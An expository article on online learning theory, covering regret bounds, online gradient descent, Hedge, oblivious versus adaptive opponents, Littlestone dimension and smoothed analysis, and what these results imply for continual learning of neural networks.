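# Online learning against adversarial and oblivious opponents, and what it says about continual learning of neural networks

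## Learning one round at a time: losses, regret and gradient descent

Online learning is the branch of machine-learning theory that studies algorithms that learn as they predict. In each round, the algorithm makes a prediction, finds out how good it was, and adjusts before the next one. The more familiar statistical learning theory separates training from testing and assumes that all the data are drawn independently from one fixed distribution (i.i.d. data). Online learning does neither, and its theorems hold for data from any source, including an opponent who chooses the data to make the algorithm fail.

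Continual learning is a more experimental field with a similar setting. Its researchers train neural networks on streams of data that change over time, and much of their work aims to keep the networks from forgetting what they learned earlier. Whether the theorems of online learning apply to these networks depends on the theorems' assumptions. The proof of the central theorem is short enough to give in full.

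### The protocol

The theory treats learning as a game of T rounds between a learner, which is the algorithm, and an opponent, which is whatever generates the data. The opponent need not have any intentions. Kakade, in *Online Convex Programming and Gradient Descent*, calls it nature, and other authors say adversary or environment. Each round t has three steps:

1. The learner chooses a vector w_t from a set W of allowed vectors.
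2. The opponent reveals a loss function f_t, which assigns a loss to every vector in W.
3. The learner pays f_t(w_t).

All the difficulty comes from the order of the first two steps, since the learner has to commit itself before it sees the loss.

A spam filter that its operator updates every day fits this description, and *Introduction to Online Convex Optimization* (Hazan, 2019) uses spam filtering as one of the standard examples. Each email is represented as a long list of zeros and ones, with one entry per dictionary word, set to one if the word occurs in the email. The filter w_t is a list of weights, one per word. It adds up the weights of the words in the email and lets the message through if the total is positive. The operator installs w_t in the morning. By the evening users have marked which messages were spam, and those marks determine the loss f_t, for example the average squared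 gap between the filter's totals and the correct answers (+1 for a valid message, −1 for spam). The operator can then calculate the loss any other filter would have had on the same mail, adjust the weights and install w_{t+1} the next morning, by which time the spammers may have changed their wording.

In the standard setting, the learner can also evaluate the choices it didn't make. *Online convex optimization in the bandit setting* (Flaxman, Kalai and McMahan, 2004) studies the harder "bandit" setting, where the learner finds out only the loss of the choice it made.

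### Regret

Suppose the filter gets 500 emails wrong in a year. To judge whether it learned anything, we need to know how many the best possible set of weights would have got wrong. If the answer is 480, the filter did nearly as well as any filter of its kind could, but if it is 20, the filter did badly.

Total loss depends on both the quality of the learner and the difficulty of the data. Orabona (2019) illustrates this in *Online Learning* with a game in which the learner guesses a number between 0 and 1 each round, and its loss is the squared error. If the numbers are drawn independently from a distribution with variance σ², the lowest possible expected total loss over T rounds is σ²T, even for a learner that knows the distribution. In Hazan's version, the learner chooses between two actions, and a fair coin decides which one is right in each round. Every algorithm then makes T/2 mistakes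 on average.

So the theory subtracts a benchmark. The static regret of the learner after T rounds is

Regret_T = Σ f_t(w_t) − min over u in W of Σ f_t(u),

where both sums run over rounds 1 to T. The first sum is what the learner paid. The second is what the best single choice would have paid, had someone picked it with all T losses in view and then held it fixed throughout. That fixed choice u is the comparator. The learner never needs to know it. It enters only into the accounting, and a good bound holds for every u in W at once.

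Regret is sublinear if it grows more slowly than T, so that regret divided by T tends to zero. This is the usual criterion for saying that an online algorithm learns. A learner whose regret is 0.1T stays 0.1 per round worse than the comparator however long it runs. A learner whose regret is 5√T is 0.5 per round worse after 100 rounds, but only 0.005 worse after a million. In the long run, it does as well on average as a fixed rule chosen with full knowledge of the data, even without assuming that future data resemble past data. Orabona notes that "overfitting" and "generalization gap" have no meaning here, because there is no separate test set and the learner is judged only by its losses on the stream.

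The benchmark can also be too weak. *Non-Stationary Online Structured Prediction with Surrogate Losses* (Sakaue, Bao and Cao, 2025) gives the example of a stream in which every label flips halfway through. Every fixed linear rule does badly on this stream, so a learner can match the best of them and still do badly. Other versions of regret therefore compare the learner with a rule that can change over time.

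### Online gradient descent and its bound

An obvious strategy, called follow-the-leader, is to play in each round whatever would have been best over all the previous rounds. In Orabona's guessing game, it guesses the average of the past numbers, and its regret is at most 4 + 4 ln T, whatever the numbers are. But it can fail completely on other losses. Let W be the interval from −1 to 1, and let the loss in each round be the learner's number multiplied by a coefficient, which is −0.5 in the first round, then +1, −1, +1, −1 and so on. From then on, the best choice in hindsight switches ends of the interval after every round, so follow-the-leader jumps from end to end and has a loss of 1 in every round after the first. A learner that stayed at 0 would have had zero loss, so the regret of follow-the-leader is at least T − 3/2.

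The cure is to move less. Zinkevich (2003), in *Online Convex Programming and Generalized Infinitesimal Gradient Ascent*, introduced the algorithm now known as online gradient descent (Orabona traces the wider framework to slightly earlier work by Gordon). After round t the learner computes the gradient g_t of f_t at w_t, the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and takes a step of size η the other way:

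w_{t+1} = the point of W nearest to w_t − η g_t.

Returning to the nearest allowed point, or projecting, matters only when the step has left W.

The guarantee needs three assumptions. The set W is closed and convex, meaning that it contains the whole straight line between any two of its points, and no two of its points are further apart than D. No gradient is longer than G. And every loss f_t is convex, which for the moment means just this inequality:

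f_t(w_t) − f_t(u) ≤ g_t · (w_t − u) for every u in W.

The proof, in the form Kakade gives, follows one quantity: the squared distance from the learner's current point to the comparator u. Since u lies in W, projecting onto W never takes the learner further from u. So the new distance is at most what it would be without the projection, and expanding the square gives

‖w_{t+1} − u‖² ≤ ‖w_t − η g_t − u‖² = ‖w_t − u‖² − 2η g_t · (w_t − u) + η²‖g_t‖².

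Move the middle term to the left, divide by 2η, and replace the length of the gradient by its limit G:

g_t · (w_t − u) ≤ (‖w_t − u‖² − ‖w_{t+1} − u‖²) / 2η + ηG²/2.

By convexity, the left-hand side is at least f_t(w_t) − f_t(u), the regret in this round. So the learner can do worse than u by more than the small term ηG²/2 only if it moves closer to u in that round. The squared distance to u, called a "potential" in such proofs, starts at no more than D², so its net decrease over all rounds is at most D².

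Now add up all T rounds. The distance terms telescope: the −‖w_2 − u‖² from round 1 cancels the +‖w_2 − u‖² from round 2, and so on down the line, until only the first and last are left. The last has a minus sign, so dropping it does no harm. What remains is

Regret_T ≤ D²/2η + ηG²T/2.

A small η makes the first term large, because the learner is slow to leave a bad starting point. A large η inflates the second, because the learner overreacts to each loss. The sum is smallest at η = D/(G√T), where both terms equal DG√T/2, and so

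Regret_T ≤ DG√T.

If D = G = 1 and T = 10,000, the step size is 0.01 and the regret is at most 100, or 0.01 per round. Two points of W can differ in loss by up to 1 in any round, so a poor learner's regret could reach 10,000. Over a million rounds, the bound is 1,000, or 0.001 per round.

The argument uses no probability and assumes no relation between one loss and the next, so the bound holds whether the opponent fixed the whole sequence beforehand (an oblivious opponent) or picks each loss based on the learner's earlier moves (an adaptive one). The bound also doesn't include the number of dimensions, as Kakade points out, though D and G may well grow with it. Setting the step size requires knowing T in advance. Hazan avoids this with a shrinking step, D/(G√t) in round t, which gives a slightly worse bound of 1.5 DG√T, or 150 in the example.

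Hazan proves that no algorithm can do much better in general, since every algorithm has regret of order DG√T in the worst case, even when the losses are i.i.d. For example, suppose W is again the interval from −1 to 1, and a fair coin decides in each round whether the loss is w or −w. The learner's expected loss is zero whatever it plays. But one side of the coin will usually come up more often, and the comparator at the better end of the interval then has a total loss below zero by the difference between the two counts, which averages about 80 in 10,000 tosses. The upper bound for the same game (D = 2, G = 1) is 200. Faster rates need more curvature in the losses. For strongly convex losses, which curve upwards at least as fast as some fixed parabola, Hazan shows that gradient descent with a different step size has regret that grows only like log T.

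### Choosing among experts

Sometimes the learner chooses from a list of options instead of a continuous range. *A decision-theoretic generalization of on-line learning and an application to boosting* (Freund and Schapire, 1997) describes a gambler who keeps losing at the races and decides to let his friends bet for him. He wants to end the season nearly as well off as if he had given all his money to the luckiest friend, without knowing in advance who that is. Researchers call the friends experts, and an expert can be anything that yields a loss between 0 and 1 in every round, such as a person, a fixed rule, or another learning algorithm.

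Freund and Schapire's Hedge algorithm gives each of the N experts an equal starting weight. In each round the learner picks an expert at random, with probabilities proportional to the weights. It then sees every expert's loss and multiplies each weight by e^(−ε × loss), where ε is a small positive number, so the weights of experts with high losses shrink quickly. The expected regret against the best expert over T rounds is of order √(T log N). Orabona's version of the bound is √(2T ln N), which for 10,000 rounds is about 303 with 100 experts and about 429 with 10,000 experts.

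The random choice is essential. If two experts always disagree, an opponent can make a deterministic learner wrong in every round, while the better expert is wrong at most half the time. Randomising helps because the opponent has to set the losses without knowing the result of the current draw.

Hedge's regret grows slowly with the number of experts because it depends only on the logarithm of that number, but the algorithm has to store and update a weight for every expert. *Provable Regret Bounds for Deep Online Learning and Control* (Chen, Minasyan and colleagues, 2022) considers learning an arbitrary yes-or-no function of an input that can take k different values. There are 2^k such functions, so running Hedge over all of them gives regret of order √(Tk) but requires 2^k weights.

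### Convex and non-convex losses

When a loss depends on a single parameter, its graph is a curve. The loss is convex if the straight segment between any two points on the curve never passes below the curve, as in a bowl. Equivalently, where the curve is smooth, it never dips below any of its tangents, which is the inequality used in the gradient descent proof. In a bowl, the slope at any point shows which way the bottom lies, and a flat spot can only be the bottom.

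Without convexity, gradient descent can fail even against the most harmless opponent, one that presents the same loss curve in every round. Suppose the curve has a shallow valley on the left, a ridge in the middle and a deep valley on the right, with the comparator u at the bottom of the deep valley. Gradient descent that starts on the left with small steps settles at the bottom of the shallow valley, where the slope is zero, and stays there. Each round then adds the difference in depth to the learner's regret without bringing it closer to u, so regret grows in proportion to T. The expansion of the square and the telescoping sum are still correct, since neither uses convexity. But the inequality f_t(w_t) − f_t(u) ≤ g_t · (w_t − u) fails, because the left side is positive while the right side is zero.

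The loss of a neural network is non-convex in its weights, even when there are only two. Suppose a network multiplies its input by w₁ and then by w₂, and we train it to return the input 1 unchanged, with loss (w₁w₂ − 1)². The weights (1, 1) and (−1, −1) both have loss 0, but at the point halfway between them, (0, 0), the network outputs 0 and the loss is 1. A convex loss could not be higher at the halfway point than at both ends. The gradient at (0, 0) is also zero, so gradient descent that started there would never leave. The squared error is convex in the network's output, as are many common losses, so the non-convexity comes from how the output depends on the weights. Chen and colleagues assume convexity only in the output, and recover something close to convexity in the weights for very wide networks whose weights stay near their random starting values.

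### Neural networks on a changing stream

In practice people train neural networks with stochastic gradient descent or a variant of it, which repeatedly picks one example or a small batch at random from the training data, computes the gradient of the loss on it, and takes a small step downhill. The update is the same as in online gradient descent, but the losses are random samples of one fixed objective. When that objective is convex, the regret bound gives a training guarantee. Hazan shows that the average of the points visited has an expected loss within 1.5 DG/√T of the minimum. For a neural network, this argument fails at the same inequality as before.

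In continual learning, the data distribution changes over time. The usual model divides the stream into tasks, and the distribution stays the same within each task. *Provable Effects of Data Replay in Continual Learning* (2026) gives the example of a network that learns to classify cars and later bicycles. *A Practical Guide to Streaming Continual Learning* (2026) adds that continual learning methods often assume the start of each task is known, an assumption that fails when the stream drifts gradually.

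Forgetting is the rise in loss on earlier tasks caused by training on later ones. Severe forgetting is called catastrophic forgetting. The simplest remedy is replay, which means training on stored or regenerated data from earlier tasks alongside the new data. With equal training budgets, *Mitigating Catastrophic Forgetting in Streaming Generative and Predictive Learning via Stateful Replay* (2025) found that a small buffer of old examples greatly reduced forgetting on streams whose tasks interfered with one another, such as successive pairs of handwritten digits, but made little difference where the data drifted only mildly. *A Practical Guide to Streaming Continual Learning* points out that if the correct answers have changed, the buffer preserves outdated information, so replay can also do harm.

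## Three ways the data can be chosen: independent draws, a fixed changing sequence, or a reacting opponent

The regret bound for online gradient descent holds whoever chooses the losses, but many other guarantees hold only against some opponents. Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, describe the possible opponents within a single framework. The opponent writes down all T loss functions before the first round, and each function takes the learner's whole history of choices as its input, so the loss in round t is f_t(w_1, …, w_t). Writing the functions in advance costs the opponent nothing, because a function of the whole history already contains a reply to everything the learner might do. The three settings differ in which functions they allow:

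- An adaptive opponent may use any functions of this kind.
- An oblivious opponent may use only functions that ignore everything except the current choice. Formally, f_t(w_1, …, w_{t−1}, w_t) = f_t(w′_1, …, w′_{t−1}, w_t) for any two histories, so the loss is simply f_t(w_t).
- With i.i.d. data, the loss is ℓ(w_t, z_t), where ℓ is the same function in every round and the examples z_1, …, z_T are independent draws from one distribution.

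I.i.d. data are a special case of the oblivious setting, since someone could make all the draws before the first round. An oblivious opponent is a special case of an adaptive one. A regret bound against adaptive opponents therefore covers all three settings, while a bound for i.i.d. data may not hold in the other two.

In the spam example, the mail is i.i.d. if each day's messages are a fresh random sample of the same traffic. It is oblivious if it changes with the seasons or with advertising trends that don't depend on the filter. It is adaptive if spammers send test messages, see which ones get through and reword the rest. Static regret is harder to interpret in the adaptive case because the spammers would have reacted differently to another filter, which policy regret takes into account.

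Arora and colleagues also define opponents with limited memory, whose losses depend only on the learner's current action and the m actions before it. An oblivious opponent has m = 0. A penalty for switching actions requires m = 1.

An oblivious opponent can still be hostile. It may know the learner's algorithm but can't see the algorithm's random choices, according to *Smoothed Analysis with Adaptive Adversaries* (Haghtalab, Roughgarden and Shetty, 2021). If the algorithm makes no random choices, the opponent can work out every move beforehand, so in the worst case it gains nothing by watching the learner.

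### Reacting and changing are separate questions

People often use "adversarial" both for data that react to the learner and for data that can change without limit, but either can occur without the other.

| How far may the data change? | The data don't depend on the learner | The data depend on the learner |
|---|---|---|
| Not at all | I.i.d. data | The same rule of reaction in every round, such as a constant fee for switching actions |
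| Within limits | Most continual learning: a stream of tasks, or gradual drift | An opponent that watches the learner but can choose only certain distributions |
| Without limit | Worst-case oblivious opponent | Worst-case adaptive opponent |

Continual learning mostly involves a fixed changing sequence. When a network learns to classify cars and then bicycles, for example, the bicycle pictures don't depend on the network's weights.

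Change can be limited in several ways. In a stream of tasks, the limit is on how often the distribution changes. *Online Learning: Stochastic and Constrained Adversaries* (Rakhlin, Sridharan and Tewari, 2011) studies an opponent whose move in each round must lie within a distance δ of its previous move. In a game where both sides choose points in a ball of radius 1, the learner's regret over T rounds is at most 2δ√(2T), which is less than 3 for δ = 0.01 and T = 10,000. Other papers limit the total change over all rounds (a variation budget) or the distributions from which the opponent may draw.

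### From low regret to low error on new data

Suppose the data are i.i.d., and let F(w) be the expected loss of w on a new draw. Online-to-batch conversion turns a bound on regret, which concerns losses on the stream, into a bound on F. It runs an online algorithm on T draws and takes the average w̄ of the vectors w_1, …, w_T that the algorithm produced. Orabona proves that if the losses are convex, then for every fixed u

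E[F(w̄)] ≤ F(u) + E[Regret_T(u)] / T,

where Regret_T(u) is the regret against u. The proof uses the order of play. The learner chooses w_t before it sees draw t, so its expected loss on that draw is the same as its expected loss on any other new draw. In effect, the learner takes a test on each example before training on it, and its average loss on the stream is an unbiased estimate of the average of F(w_1), …, F(w_T). By convexity, F(w̄) is no larger than that average. An expected regret of 100 over 10,000 draws therefore gives a vector whose expected loss on new data is within 0.01 of the best.

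*On the Generalization Ability of On-Line Learning Algorithms* (Cesa-Bianchi, Conconi and Gentile, 2001) proved guarantees of this kind for arbitrary online algorithms, including bounds on the probability of a bad result. In Orabona's version, for losses between 0 and 1, a guarantee that fails with probability at most δ has an extra term of 2√(2 ln(2/δ)/T). With T = 10,000 draws and δ = 0.05, that term is about 0.054.

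Only the averaging step needs convexity. If the loss is not convex, one can instead pick one of the T vectors at random, and its expected loss satisfies the same bound. The conversion would therefore work for a neural network if someone proved a regret bound for the network.

The conversion depends on the i.i.d. assumption. In a stream of tasks, draw t is still new to the learner, but it comes from the current task, so the learner's loss on it is evidence about that task only. A low average loss on the stream doesn't guarantee a low loss on earlier or future tasks.

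Rakhlin and colleagues prove the converse for i.i.d. data, where any problem that can be learned from a batch of draws can also be learned online with sublinear regret. The learner can retrain each round on all the draws so far, and its excess loss shrinks as the sample grows. On other sequences, even very simple rules that can be learned from a batch can be impossible to learn online.

### A fixed sequence that defeats every learner

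A threshold rule on the interval from 0 to 1 has a threshold a, and labels an input x as 1 if x ≥ a and 0 otherwise. In each round t, the learner sees an input x_t, predicts its label, and then finds out the correct label. Its loss is 1 if the prediction was wrong and 0 if it was right.

If the inputs are i.i.d. and some threshold produces the labels, this is easy. The learner can place its threshold anywhere between the largest input labelled 0 so far and the smallest labelled 1. It can then make a mistake only if the next input falls into that gap and becomes the new largest 0 or smallest 1. After n examples, the chance of this is at most 2/(n + 1), since each of the n + 1 examples is equally likely to be the last to arrive. Summing this bound over 10,000 rounds gives fewer than 20 expected mistakes.

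Now suppose that an opponent prepares a sequence before the game. The first input is 1/2, and a fair coin decides its label. If the label is 1, the threshold must be at or below 1/2, and the next input is 1/4. If the label is 0, the threshold must be above 1/2, and the next input is 3/4. The opponent keeps taking the midpoint of the interval where the threshold can still lie and flipping a coin for its label. If the first three labels are 1, 0 and 0, the first four inputs are 1/2, 1/4, 3/8 and 7/16.

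Even a learner that knows the whole scheme can't predict a fair coin, so it makes T/2 mistakes on average. But after T rounds, every threshold in some interval of length 2^(−T) still matches all the labels, so the best threshold makes no mistakes and the learner's expected regret is T/2.

The opponent flipped all its coins in advance, so learning can be hard even against an oblivious opponent. Randomising helped the learner choose among experts, but it doesn't help here. The sequence is hard because each input falls where the earlier labels leave the answer open, which happens less and less often with i.i.d. inputs.

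The example doesn't contradict the DG√T bound for gradient descent, because the number of mistakes is not a convex function of the threshold. A common convex substitute is the hinge loss, which also penalises correct answers if the input lies too close to the threshold. With this loss and bounded weights, gradient descent has low regret on the midpoint sequence, but its predictions are no better than before. Its regret can be low despite this because the inputs lie so close to the threshold that even the best rule has a high hinge loss.

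The sequence also needs unlimited precision, since every round adds a binary digit to the input. If the inputs can take only finitely many values, there is a finite number c of different thresholds. A learner that always predicts with the majority of the thresholds still consistent with the data eliminates at least half of them with each mistake. *How many mistakes does it take to learn an interval?* (Daga and Ramu, 2026) restates the classical result that an opponent can force exactly log₂ c mistakes, rounded down, which is 32 for 32-bit inputs.

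### VC dimension and Littlestone dimension

Two numbers describe how hard a class of yes-or-no rules is to learn, one for i.i.d. data and one for arbitrary sequences.

The VC dimension, named after Vapnik and Chervonenkis, is the size of the largest set of inputs that the class can label in every possible way. Thresholds can give a single input either label, but they can't give the label 1 to the smaller of two inputs and 0 to the larger, so their VC dimension is 1.

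The Littlestone dimension lets each input depend on the labels of the earlier ones. It is defined using trees with an input at every branching point, where one branch stands for the label 1 and the other for 0. The class shatters a tree if, for every path from the top to the bottom, some rule in the class agrees with all the labels along it. The Littlestone dimension is the depth of the deepest tree that the class shatters. The class of thresholds shatters the tree of midpoints at any depth, and *When are Local Queries Useful for Robust Learning?* (2022) uses this to prove that its Littlestone dimension is infinite, which it describes as well known. The VC dimension is never larger than the Littlestone dimension, because a tree may use the same input at every branching point of a level.

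Littlestone proved in 1988 that this depth is also the smallest number of mistakes that a deterministic learner can guarantee when some rule in the class fits all the labels. His learner keeps the rules that agree with the data so far. For each new input, it groups these rules by the label they predict and chooses the label whose group has the larger Littlestone dimension. If both groups had the same dimension as the whole, joining their trees under the new input would give a deeper tree than the definition allows. So at least one group has a smaller dimension than the whole. A mistake leaves the learner with the group it didn't choose, which lowers the dimension by at least one.

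The dimension can be far larger than the VC dimension, even for simple finite problems. Intervals on a line have VC dimension 2, but by Daga and Ramu's formula, an opponent can force 38 mistakes on intervals over a million points. They also show that the obvious strategy, waiting for a positive example and then searching for each endpoint separately, is slightly worse than optimal. On seven points, an opponent can force five mistakes from this strategy, while the optimal strategy makes at most four.

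If no rule fits all the labels, the same dimensions determine the regret. For a class of VC dimension d and Littlestone dimension L, regret is of order √(dT) with i.i.d. data and √(LT) against a worst-case opponent, up to logarithmic factors. Blanchard and Kpotufe (2025) point out in *Distributionally-Constrained Adversaries in Online Learning* that when the opponent can choose any inputs, sublinear regret is possible exactly when the Littlestone dimension is finite, whether the opponent is oblivious or adaptive. They call classes that satisfy this condition "somewhat contrived". Adding rules to a class can't reduce its Littlestone dimension, so every class that contains the thresholds fails the condition, including linear classifiers and neural networks with real-valued inputs.

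How an opponent chooses the labels matters much less than how it chooses the inputs. Rakhlin and colleagues show that if the inputs are i.i.d., regret is of the same order as in ordinary statistical learning, even when an opponent picks the labels. If an opponent picks the inputs, labels set by fair coin flips are about as hard for the learner as any others. This is encouraging for continual learning, where nobody chooses the inputs to exploit the learner's uncertainty, but it leaves open how much the inputs can change before regret gets worse.

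### Smoothed opponents

Smoothed analysis limits how precisely the opponent can choose the data. It was first used to explain why some algorithms, such as the simplex method for linear programming, are fast in practice even though rare inputs make them extremely slow. A little random noise, such as measurement error, usually turns those inputs into ones the algorithm can solve quickly.

In online learning, the smoothed opponent chooses a distribution in each round, and the input is a random draw from it. The distribution must be σ-smooth, which means the probability of any set is at most 1/σ times its probability under the uniform distribution. With σ = 1, only the uniform distribution qualifies. With σ = 0.01 on the interval from 0 to 1, the opponent can put all its probability into an interval of length 0.01, but not into a shorter one. The opponent therefore can't reliably continue the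 midpoint sequence. After 20 halvings, the interval in which the threshold can lie is so short that the next input falls into it with probability at most about one in 10,000.

A finite VC dimension is then enough. An oblivious smoothed opponent fixes its distributions in advance, so the inputs are independent, although their distributions differ. *Smoothed Analysis of Online and Differentially Private Learning* (Haghtalab, Roughgarden and Shetty, 2020) uses this independence to prove a regret bound of order √(dT ln(T/σ)). The learner uses a finite list of representative rules, chosen so that every rule in the class differs from some representative only on a small set of inputs. The proof must then show that few inputs fall into these sets. An adaptive opponent can correlate each input with the earlier ones, and the standard argument then gives only a useless bound of order T.

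Haghtalab and colleagues closed the gap in 2021 by showing that an adaptive smoothed opponent's T inputs can be generated together with a larger collection of independent uniform draws, roughly 1/σ per round, so that the collection almost certainly contains all the inputs. A small set fixed in advance then contains at most as many inputs as uniform draws, however the opponent reacts. The resulting regret bound is of order √(dT ln(T/(dσ))) plus a smaller term, again up to logarithmic factors, and a lower bound nearly matches it. A smoothed opponent therefore gains very little by reacting. Its precision also matters little, since dividing σ by a thousand adds only about 7 to the logarithm.

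The uniform distribution is a poor reference for photographs, which occupy a tiny part of the space of possible pixel values. But the definition also works with other reference distributions, and for a stream of K tasks we can use the equal mixture of all K task distributions. No task can give a set more than K times the probability that the mixture gives it, so the stream is smooth with σ = 1/K, whatever the order of the tasks. By Blanchard and Kpotufe's bound for smoothed opponents, regret is then at most of order √(dT log T · log(KT)). Over a million rounds, going from 10 tasks to 1,000 raises this bound by about 13%.

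This bound requires the learner to know the mixture in advance, which is rarely possible in continual learning. It also compares the learner with a single rule for all the tasks, which is a weak benchmark if tasks conflict, as in the stream whose labels flip halfway through.

### Opponents limited to a set of distributions

Blanchard and Kpotufe study a more general opponent, which may draw inputs from any distribution in a given set 𝒰. The inputs are i.i.d. if 𝒰 contains only one distribution, and the opponent is unrestricted if 𝒰 contains all distributions. Smoothed opponents lie in between. They ask which combinations of a class of rules and a set 𝒰 allow sublinear regret.

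For oblivious opponents and classes of finite VC dimension, their answer uses a version of Littlestone's tree with distributions in place of single inputs. Each branching point has a distribution from 𝒰, or a mixture of several, and each of its two branches has a rule. The two rules must disagree with probability at least ε under that distribution, and rules further down a branch must disagree with that branch's rule with probability at most ε/3 under the same distribution. Sublinear regret is possible exactly when, for every ε > 0, there is a limit to the depth of such trees.

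The condition for adaptive opponents depends on how many more mistakes the opponent can threaten, given the data seen so far. An input is critical at depth k if, whichever label it receives, the opponent can still threaten k − 1 further mistakes. To use such inputs, the opponent needs a distribution in 𝒰 that gives them a total probability of at least ε. Let k(ε) be the greatest depth at which it has one. Sublinear regret is possible exactly when k(ε) is finite for every ε > 0, and the regret is then at most of order εT + √((k(ε) + 1) T log T), with ε chosen to minimize this bound. k(ε) is the Littlestone dimension if the opponent is unrestricted, and at most of order d log(2d/ε) if it has only one distribution.

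Blanchard and Kpotufe use rules arranged on trees to show that the two conditions can differ. In one such tree, every node has infinitely many children, one for each number between 0 and 1. Each rule gives the label 1 to the nodes on a path from the root down to some node, and 0 to all others. The VC dimension of this set of rules is 1. In each round, the opponent names a node, and one of its children is drawn uniformly at random.

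An adaptive opponent starts at the root and flips a coin to label the child that nature draws. It names that child next if the label is 1 and repeats the same node if the label is 0. Every learner is wrong half the time, yet some path fits all the labels. An oblivious opponent has to name all its nodes before it knows which children nature will draw. Any path fixed in advance contains at most one child of each node, and a uniform draw hits that child with probability zero. Every rule therefore gives the label 0 to practically everything the learner sees, so a learner that always predicts 0 has no regret. The adaptive opponent's advantage comes entirely from seeing nature's earlier draws, since it never looks at the learner's predictions.

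For linear classifiers, any set 𝒰 that allows sublinear regret against oblivious opponents also allows it against adaptive ones, though perhaps at a slower rate. The condition is that, for some fixed reference distribution, any slab between two parallel planes that has very little probability under it also has little under every distribution in 𝒰. A single algorithm achieves sublinear regret for every such 𝒰 without being given 𝒰. Whether one algorithm can do this for general classes is still open. Blanchard and Kpotufe note that the linear result covers classification with the last layer of a neural network. It doesn't cover training the layers below, which changes the inputs to the last layer.

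*Oracle-Efficient Hybrid Online Learning with Unknown Distribution* (Wu, Sima and Szpankowski, 2024) also assumes no advance knowledge of the distributions, in a setting close to a stream of tasks. The input distribution changes up to K times, at unknown times and in unknown ways, while an opponent picks the labels. For classes of finite VC dimension, the paper's algorithm achieves regret of order T^(4/5) K^(1/5), up to logarithmic factors. An earlier algorithm achieves √(KT log T) but has to work with an exponentially large list of rules. For a million rounds and ten changes, ignoring constants and logarithms, the new bound is 100,000, or 0.1 per round, and the earlier one is about 3,200, or 0.003 per round. The new algorithm avoids the long list by assuming an optimisation oracle, a subroutine that finds the rule with the lowest total loss on any data it is given. Gradient descent on a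 neural network is not guaranteed to find that rule.

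## When an opponent gains by watching the learner

The adaptive opponent in the tree example never looks at the learner's predictions, but other opponents, such as spammers, do. Whether watching helps them depends mostly on what the learner's past choices reveal about its next one. The comparison here uses static regret, and the answers are different under policy regret.

### Learners that make no random choices

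Suppose a learner chooses between two experts, A and B, by following the one with the lower total loss so far, and picks A if they are tied. An opponent wants to assign a loss of 1 to whichever expert the learner follows, and 0 to the other. The learner follows A in round 1, so A loses 1. The learner then follows B in round 2, and B loses 1, which restores the tie. The losses keep alternating between A and B, so the opponent can write down the whole sequence before the game. After 10,000 rounds the learner has lost 10,000 and each expert 5,000, so the regret is 5,000 whether or not the opponent was watching.

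If a deterministic learner has a regret bound against oblivious opponents, the same bound holds against adaptive ones, because an adaptive opponent "gains no new information during the execution of the algorithm" (*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, 2024). A deterministic learner and a given adaptive strategy always produce the same sequence of losses, and the oblivious bound already covers every sequence.

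### Fresh random choices in every round

This argument fails for a randomised learner. An oblivious bound averages over the learner's random choices while holding the losses fixed. If the opponent reacts to those choices, the losses change with them, and the average no longer describes the game.

Hedge, which picks experts at random in proportion to their weights, keeps its guarantee even when the opponent sees its past picks. Suppose it gives expert A a probability of 0.6. The opponent chose all the past losses, so it can calculate that probability without watching the learner. Even if it saw which expert the learner drew yesterday, that wouldn't help it predict today's draw, because the two draws are independent.

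Suggala and Netrapalli (2019), in *Online Non-Convex Learning*, turn this observation into a proof, adapting a lemma from a 2006 textbook by Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi. They need it for Follow the Perturbed Leader, an algorithm that adds random noise to the past losses and plays whatever then looks best. But the argument covers any learner whose distribution P_t over choices in round t depends only on the past losses f_1, …, f_{t−1}. Write f_t(P_t) for the expected loss under that distribution, suppose the learner's regret against every oblivious opponent is at most B, and fix a comparator u. The proof works backwards:

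1. In the last round, the opponent wants to make f_T(P_T) − f_T(u) as large as possible. P_T depends only on the earlier losses, so the best choice of f_T does too. The learner's earlier draws don't enter into it.
2. In the round before, the opponent wants the largest sum of that round's difference and the best it can then achieve in round T. Again, both depend only on the losses.
3. Continuing back to round 1 gives a list of losses that the opponent could have fixed before the game. No adaptive strategy does better against this learner and this u.
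4. A list fixed before the game is an oblivious opponent, so the total is at most B.

Since this holds for every u, it also holds for the best fixed choice in hindsight. The bound applies to the learner's expected loss in each round given the past, and its actual loss may be higher because its choices are random. If losses are between 0 and 1, Azuma's inequality implies that over 10,000 rounds, with probability 95%, the total actual loss exceeds the sum of these expected losses by at most about 122. This limit grows in proportion to √T, like Hedge's regret bound.

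### Random choices that persist

Hedge can be modified so that the learner draws a random number U between 0 and 1 before the first round and reuses it in every round. The learner follows A if U is below A's current probability, and B otherwise. Against an oblivious opponent, this does not change the expected regret, because the learner still follows A with the same probability in any given round. The bound for two experts over 10,000 rounds is therefore still about 118.

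An adaptive opponent can do much better. In every odd round, it sets both losses to zero and observes which expert the learner chooses. The weights and U don't change, so the learner has to choose the same expert in the next round. The opponent then gives that expert a loss of 1 and the other a loss of 0. The learner loses 5,000 in total, while the better expert loses at most 2,500, so the regret is at least 2,500.

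Follow the Perturbed Leader has the same weakness if it draws its noise only once. According to *Adaptive Online Prediction by Following the Perturbed Leader*, an adaptive opponent may eventually learn the noise and use it to force a large loss, but drawing new noise every round restores the bounds. *Relax and Localize* (2012) points out that earlier methods could reuse one draw because they assumed an oblivious opponent. *Oracle-Efficient Online Learning for Beyond Worst-Case Adversaries* (2022) describes a similar problem with an algorithm that generates random data, called hints, to help it choose. If the algorithm reuses its hints, the opponent can correlate future labels with them and force high regret. The issue also arises whenever two learners play each other, even if neither is designed to exploit the other. For example, Liu, Farina and Ozdaglar (2026) use perturbed-leader updates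 in *Computing Equilibrium beyond Unilateral Deviation* to solve a two-player game, in which each player's losses depend on the other's moves.

Sometimes the rest of the learner depends too heavily on the random choice for that choice to be redrawn by itself. *Private Learning Implies Online Learning* (Gonen, Hazan and Moran, 2019) studies a learner that first draws a random list of rules and then runs Hedge on the list. For any data fixed in advance, the list has at least a 15/16 chance of containing a rule with an error rate of at most 1/4. But an adaptive opponent may learn from the learner's answers which rules are on the list, and then choose examples on which all of them do badly.

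Their repair works for any learner with an oblivious regret bound R(T). It runs T copies of the learner, each with its own random seed, and shows every copy all the losses. In round t, it follows copy t. The opponent sees each copy act only once, so it can learn about that copy's seed only after the copy's turn has passed. The combined learner's choice in round t therefore depends only on the past losses and a seed the opponent has learned nothing about, as the backward argument requires. This means an adaptive opponent can do no better than one that fixes its losses in advance. On a fixed sequence, all the copies have the same expected loss in any given round, so switching between them doesn't change the expected total loss, and the expected regret is again at most R(T).

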